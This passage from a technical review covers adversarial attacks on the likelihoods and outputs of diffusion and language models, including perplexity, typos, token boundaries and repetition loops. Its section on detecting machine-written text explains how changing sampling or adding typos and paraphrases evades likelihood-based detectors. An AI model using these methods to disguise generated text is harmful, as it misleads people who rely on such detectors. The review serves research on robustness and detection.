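A controlled test has to use the same random noise for the original and attacked prompts, since new noise changes the picture even when the prompt stays the same. It should then compare the attack's effect with the effects of new noise, a harmless paraphrase and random spelling mistakes of the same length. FID would miss many failures, because a sharp picture of the wrong animal can still look realistic. CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches a text, are more suitable if they compare the attacked picture with the *original* prompt. But Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a text encoder from the same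 family as CLIP's, so people should check some of the pictures too.

### Likelihoods at this scale

None of the papers described here on attacking text-to-image models reports a likelihood before and after the perturbation, though other researchers may have published such a test. AdvDM comes closest, but it uses the training loss as a stand-in for the likelihood, and its experiments measure FID and precision.

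We cannot conclude from a damaged edit alone that an attack lowered the likelihood. Xue and Chen also tested a version of AdvDM with the sign reversed, which makes the code easier to denoise. Ordinary AdvDM raised the FID of edited images from 166 to 297, and the reversed version raised it to 221. If the loss tracks the likelihood even roughly, an attack can spoil an edit by either lowering or raising the likelihood.

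Researchers could test this directly in latent space by computing log p(z | c) with the probability-flow ODE, perturbing the pixels through the encoder, and comparing the drop in log p(z | c) with the drop from random changes of the same size. Using the guided noise estimate in the same equation would give the density of the samples that a deterministic guided sampler produces. Both densities depend on how the encoder represents the images, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument for using density ratios applies here too.

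### Adversarial training for better samples

Researchers have tried adversarial training on a text-to-image model, but for a different purpose. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness*, want to reduce the errors that build up during sampling. In training, a denoiser sees real images with added noise. In sampling, it sees its own imperfect output from the previous step. Wang and colleagues prepare it for this by training on the worst small perturbation of the noisy image:

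$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \eta}\ \big\|\hat n(x_t+\delta,\,t) - n - \delta/b_t\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

The correct noise estimate changes by δ/b_t, which is the same equivariance that Briglia and colleagues use. Wang and colleagues update the model after every step of the search for δ, which made training 2.6 times as fast as standard PGD training.

On CIFAR-10 with ten sampling steps, further ordinary training gave an FID of 21.9, training with random Gaussian perturbations gave 20.1, and training with adversarial perturbations gave 15.9. With 50 steps, random and adversarial perturbations gave almost equal FIDs of 3.4 and 3.3. Adversarial perturbations therefore improved on random ones most when the sampler took few steps and made larger errors. Briglia and colleagues' adversarial training had worsened FID on clean photographs, so the same kind of training can improve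 or worsen FID, perhaps depending on the size of the perturbations.

For text-to-image generation, Wang and colleagues trained a latent consistency model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Such a model learns to produce the same output from neighbouring points on the path from noise to image, which lets it turn a noisy code into a clean one in very few steps. They perturbed the less noisy of two neighbouring codes and trained the model to keep its outputs consistent. With eight steps and 30,000 prompts, FID improved from 12.62 to 10.68, while the CLIP score hardly changed, from 30.47 to 30.53. They did not compare these perturbations with random ones in this experiment.

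The main experiments measured samples generated without an attack, so they don't show whether the model resists protective perturbations or changed prompts. The training also doesn't change the image encoder. If an attack makes the encoder output the code of a grey picture, even a perfect denoiser can't recover the original from it.

"Adversarial training" can also mean training with a discriminator, as in a GAN. *Adversarial Training for Pixel Diffusion* (2026) does this to improve the pictures and does not test robustness.

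### Which goals the large-scale tests share

The table pairs findings on small models with the closest test on a text-to-image model in the papers discussed here.

| Small-scale finding | Closest large-scale test | Attack goal |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes move a VAE's code and its output | Encoder attack by Salman and colleagues | Same for the code, but judged by edited pictures |
| PGD lowers a flow's likelihood | AdvDM | Different: raise the denoising loss and spoil pictures |
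| Small changes raise the likelihood of noise or photographs | None | – |
| Adversarial training stabilizes a flow's likelihood | Training by Wang and colleagues | Different: better samples, with no attacker |
| Perturbing a diffusion sampler ruins its pictures | None | – |
| Proofs limit the fall in a VAE's ELBO or the change in its output | None | – |
| Smooth images get high likelihoods | None with a text condition | – |

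Even for the encoder attack, only the direction of the result carries over, because the perturbation sizes are hard to compare. Kuzina and colleagues allowed changes of 26 grey levels per value on MNIST, while Liang and Wu allowed 17 on Stable Diffusion. The attack on Stable Diffusion was therefore weaker per value, but its ℓ2 budget was about 21 times as large, because a 512 × 512 colour image has a thousand times as many values as an MNIST image.

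## Attacks on the likelihoods and outputs of language models

Like autoregressive image models, language models compute an exact probability for any input, so researchers can attack their likelihoods directly. This is hard to do with text-to-image models. Language models predict text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a tokenizer splits the text into tokens before the model processes it.

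### From tokens to perplexity

Suppose a tokenizer turns "Dogs bark." into three tokens and adds a marker for the end of the text. A model gives these four tokens probabilities of 0.001, 0.05, 0.4 and 0.5, each conditional on the tokens before it. By the chain rule, the text's probability is their product, 0.00001, and its log-likelihood is −11.5 nats. The NLL is therefore 2.88 nats per token. Papers usually report perplexity, the exponential of this average:

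$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

The perplexity here is 17.8, equivalent to a uniform choice among 17.8 tokens at each step. If a misspelling of "bark" reduces the second probability to 0.00005 and the others stay the same, perplexity rises to 100. In practice the later probabilities change too, because they depend on the misspelt word.

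Total and average log-probability can rank texts differently. If the end marker has a probability of 0.0001 as the first token, the empty text is ten times as probable as "Dogs bark.", but its perplexity is 10,000. Averages also hide local errors. In a text of 1,000 tokens, raising one token's negative log-probability by 10 nats raises the average by only 0.01 nats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a model that copies some long bit strings correctly and confidently must copy others wrongly, even though their perplexity is almost as low.

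### Swapping words instead of changing pixels

PGD changes each pixel value by a small amount, but tokens are discrete and can't be changed gradually. The simplest budget for text is therefore the number of words the attacker may change, as in *Residue-Based Natural Language Adversarial Attack Detection* (2022). This budget does not preserve meaning, since changing "good" to "bad" is a single edit. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) instead fixes a list of similar words for each position, and accepts a substitute only if a language model's log-probability for the surrounding words falls by no more than 5. This rule keeps the text natural, but it is unsuitable for testing how far likelihoods can fall because it excludes the largest falls.

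The attacker also needs a replacement for the gradient step. Each token enters the network as a vector e, its embedding. If the attacker replaces token w with w′, the log-likelihood changes by roughly

$$\log\frac{p(w' \mid \text{before})}{p(w \mid \text{before})} + (e_{w'} - e_w)\cdot\nabla_{e_w}\log p(\text{after} \mid \text{before}, w)$$

The first term is exact, because the model outputs a probability for every possible token at once. The second uses a gradient to estimate the effect on the later tokens. This estimate can be poor when the embeddings are far apart, so the attacker has to rescore the best candidates. Without further limits, such swaps often produce nonsense. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) gives an example that turns the French for "Why do this?" into "building do this?".

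With 50 candidate replacements for each of 20 words, an attacker can try all 1,000 single swaps, but there are 475,000 ways to swap two words at once. Most attackers therefore choose one swap at a time, keeping the best at each step. This search can miss good combinations, so a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness.

The counting bound also applies to text. If each word has k allowed versions, at least one variant of the text has a negative log-likelihood of log₂ k bits per word or more. Eight versions give a bound of 3 bits per word, and 64 give 6. Limiting the number of edits lowers the bound considerably. A 20-word sentence with at most two swaps and ten alternatives per word has 19,201 variants, so the bound is only 0.7 bits per word. Almost any real sentence exceeds that before an attack, so the bound is of little use for small edits.

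#### Nonsense that scores well

In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022) replaced words in eight-word sentences to make a sentence less probable under one model while keeping it at least as probable under another. They then asked people which of two sentences they would be more likely to encounter.

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, assigned "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40.45. It assigned "You can reach his stories on an instant" −64.92, about 40 billion times less probable, yet all ten readers chose it over the first. For all nine models, people also generally preferred the original sentences to altered versions that the model scored at least as high, although GPT-2's scores matched people's choices best overall.

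The search could replace every word, so these results show that nonsense can score well, but not how much a small edit can change the score. Readers' choices are also an imperfect substitute for the true density. GPT-2 scored "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him", a real Reddit comment, higher than a sentence about rust, while all ten readers chose the rust sentence. A reader who doesn't recognize the name can't judge how often people write about him. The antelope sentence is better evidence of a model error because it is ungrammatical.

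### Why the most probable text is often bad

An attacker who could change a text without limit would look for the most probable one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find the most probable outputs of translation models. Every additional token lowers a text's probability, so their search could discard any unfinished translation that was already less probable than the best finished one. The most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of 2,169 English sentences, and the share ranged from 25.8% to 51.8% across four models. Ordinary beam search keeps only a few of the most probable partial translations. It never returned an empty translation, and it produced good ones because it failed to find the most probable output.

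Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, explain why even a perfect model could behave like this. Suppose a paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contain one of ten bad outputs instead. One of the bad outputs becomes the most probable text once the ten together make up more than about 8 in 10^30 of the examples. For a short sentence with 20 good translations, they would have to make up more than a third. Consistent with this explanation, the empty output has the highest probability most often in tasks where many answers are acceptable. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, found that it almost never does when the task is to inflect a single word.

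Yoshida and colleagues also ran the exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model, with 1,000 prompts. The most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of the prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. When Yoshida and colleagues fixed the output length for a translation model and a story model, the most probable texts were mostly fluent if the length was sufficient.

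#### Repetition loops

Searching for fairly long text that has high probability under a language model often produces loops. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts by up to 200 tokens each. They counted a passage as a loop if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| How the text arose | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
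|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most probable token each time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random draw from the top 40 tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Random draw from the top 95% of probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Random draw from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% |

Once a loop has started, each repetition makes the next one more probable. Even so, 200 tokens at a perplexity of 1.48 have a probability of only about 10^−34, so stopping immediately is more probable unless the model assigns it an even lower probability. When Holtzman and colleagues widened the beam to 64 partial texts, GPT-2 Large stopped immediately.

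Loops resemble the single-coloured images to which image models assign high likelihoods. Both are easy to predict from what came before, and rare in random samples despite their high individual probability. But images in a data set all have the same number of values, so they have no equivalent of the empty text. Users encounter loops because many systems deliberately choose probable tokens, whereas ordinary image samplers rarely produce a plain colour.

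There is also better evidence that loops involve model error. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens (words or word pieces) appeared at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most probable token, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its answers, and one with 32 billion in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had learned to imitate the answers of QwQ-32B, looped in 30%, while QwQ-32B itself looped in 4%. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had imitated QwQ-32B perfectly, it would have looped no more often, so the difference must come from errors in learning. No comparable test shows that the high score of plain images is an error.

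Training data also matter. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, found a strong correlation between loops and repetition in the training text, and reduced looping by making the model ignore some of the repeated words during training. *Breaking the Likelihood Trap* (2026) reports that newer models still produce both loops and dull, generic wording, and proposes a correction that is stronger when the model is more confident.

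### Typos, paraphrases and token boundaries

Adding one letter to a sentence can change its likelihood more than reversing its meaning does. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives GPT-2's perplexity as 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

The model should give the typo a lower probability, because few people write "goodd". If the correct sentence has four tokens and the misspelt one five, the log-likelihood falls by about 15 nats. A fall of that size would be right if people made this typo about once for every 3.6 million correct sentences. They probably make it more often, so part of the fall is probably excess drop. For common phrases, researchers could check this by counting both spellings in a large collection of text. They can't do the same for photographs, because no exact image occurs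 often enough to count.

Perplexity rises with the number of typos, but the best figures come from a weak model. Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, trained a small language model for five hours on one graphics card and then randomly replaced characters in its test sentences. Perplexity rose from 269 to 18,581 when they replaced 10% of the characters, and to 46,543 at 20%. At 20%, the model did worse than one that gives all 32,001 tokens equal probability, which would have a perplexity of 32,001.

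The perplexity of their alternative model, which receives each word as a small picture, rose only from 139 to 185 when 10% of characters were changed. This rise of 0.4 bits per token is suspiciously small, because recording which characters changed already takes about 0.47 bits per character, or nearly 2 bits for a four-letter token. The score may therefore measure how well the model predicts clean words after noisy ones rather than the likelihood of the noisy text.

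Paraphrasing can raise a text's likelihood without any search. In *Echoes in AI* (2025), LLaMA-3 paraphrased ten human-written stories, which lowered their perplexity by 15% on average. Paraphrasing also changed how the stories ranked, with a rank correlation of only 0.55 between their scores before and after.

#### The same text in different tokens

An attacker who can submit tokens instead of text may not have to change a single letter. For example, Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, point out that "probable" can be one token or the two tokens "prob" and "able". The probability of a text is the sum over all token sequences that spell it:

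$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_{\text{tokens that spell the text}} p(\text{tokens})$$

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, note that researchers usually compute only one term of this sum, for the token sequence that the tokenizer produces. These single terms can add up to less than one over all texts, because the model gives some probability to token sequences that never occur in training. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated the full sum and found that using it changed the log-likelihood by no more than 0.5% in most cases, though by more for text with long, complex words.

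The usual token sequence therefore carries nearly all of the text's probability. A system that scores whatever tokens it receives may rate an ordinary sentence as extremely improbable if it arrives as a different sequence. A simple defence is to turn the tokens back into text and tokenize it again before scoring.

### Detecting machine-written text

Likelihood-based detectors flag text that is too predictable, so getting machine-written text past them takes a likelihood-lowering attack.

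Changing how the model samples its words may be enough to evade a detector that flags low-perplexity text. In the results of Holtzman and colleagues, a perplexity threshold of 10 would separate the average human text (12.38) from text sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step (6.88). But text sampled from the top 95% of probability scores 13.13, which makes it slightly less predictable than human writing. Adding typos also works, and if each one adds 15 nats to the text's negative log-likelihood, about ten would raise the perplexity of a 200-token text from 6.88 to 12.38.

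In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 detectors on more than 6 million machine-written texts. The texts cover 11 language models, 8 kinds of writing, 4 methods of choosing the next word and 11 attacks, including paraphrasing, synonyms, misspellings, extra spaces and lookalike letters from other alphabets. They found that attacks, unfamiliar models and changes in how the model chooses the next word easily fooled the detectors.

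Later detectors did much better on the same collection. According to *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), the best two teams in a competition scored 99.3% without attacks and 97.7% with them, so the attacks more than tripled the error rate, from 0.7% to 2.3%. The competition tested only attacks that the teams knew about. These results are also weak evidence about likelihoods, because a detector can learn other signs of machine writing.

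Attacks that change spelling or characters are the easiest to undo. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) removes most of their effect by cleaning up the text before classifying it, but attacks that reword the text remain difficult to counter. The paper also notes that the RAID benchmark covers only generators and attacks available in 2024.

Some detectors correct the likelihood, much as Serrà and colleagues did for images. One of them, Binoculars, compares how improbable a text is under one model with how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) tests Binoculars and six scores from a single model. For each human text, the test includes one machine-written counterpart and all 11 attacked versions of that counterpart. Thresholds are set for a target false-positive rate of 5%. Comparing versions of the same text separates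 the effect of an attack from differences between topics.

Attacks can also cause false alarms. Paraphrasing made the human-written stories in *Echoes in AI* more predictable, so a detector might flag the work of someone who had only asked for help with style. Detectors that look for other signs of machine writing could make the same mistake. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories, and all three shifted 13 features of style in the same direction. Asking them to preserve the author's voice reduced the shift but did not reverse it.

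### Chat models and hidden probabilities

The initial training of a language model estimates the density of its training text. Developers then usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. A common method rewards good answers and penalizes moving too far from the original model. If r is the reward for an answer y to a prompt x, and β the weight of the penalty, the ideal result is

$$p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

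With β = 0.1, a reward higher by 1 multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 22,000. The new model still assigns an exact probability to every answer, but that probability no longer estimates how often people write it. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compared such models with their originals on nine collections of text and found that the further training had worsened their perplexity, even on conversations with chat assistants.

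This complicates the excess drop, which requires a true density for comparison. For an original model, the true density is that of the kind of text it trained on. A chat model has no such natural reference, so researchers can measure its sensitivity but have no agreed way to decide how much of it is legitimate.

With many commercial models, outsiders can't measure even the sensitivity, because the service returns text without the probability of each token. Estimating these probabilities by sampling is impractical. A 200-token text with a perplexity of 12.38 has a probability of about 10^−218, so sampling would almost certainly never produce it. Even for a single token with a probability of 0.001, an estimate accurate to within about 10% takes around 100,000 samples. Researchers can instead score the text with an open model, as *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* does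 with Falcon-7B, but this measures the open model's likelihoods, not those of the model that wrote the text.

### Do larger models resist better?

Most scaling studies measure whether a model still gives the right answer under attack. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe et al., 2024) warns that experiments with a few model sizes and a fixed amount of computation support only limited conclusions, because attackers can also use more computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) cites their work for the finding that larger models are not consistently more robust, but attacks improve predictably with more computation. Attacks that try to make a chat model answer requests it should refuse also test its behaviour, so their success rates are not evidence about its likelihoods.

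Results are mixed on whether larger models handle typos better. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) added typos to up to 16 tokens in questions that each model had answered correctly, and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that larger models generally did better but still lost accuracy, especially on mathematics. *LANTERN* (2026) found no clear link between size and robustness and suggests that the training data may matter more.

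Tests with unusual token boundaries support that suspicion, because models of similar size differ widely. In *Broken Tokens?* (2025), random boundaries lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.7 percentage points for Qwen-2.5-7B, 11.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.3 for OLMo-2-7B. Jain and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B became better during training at solving programming problems with unusual boundaries, particularly once it began learning to follow instructions. Its internal states also became less sensitive to the boundaries in every layer they tracked except the last, where sensitivity grew. Because the last layer determines the token probabilities, a model's likelihoods can change even when its answers stay the same.

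A language model can process the typo "goodd" correctly and still assign it a tiny probability. None of these studies measures how the drop in a text's log-likelihood under attack changes as models grow, and the direction of that change should depend on the attack. If small models underestimate how often people make typos, a more accurate model's log-likelihood should fall less when someone adds one. But it should fall more when a word swap turns a sentence into nonsense that a small model would still rate as likely.
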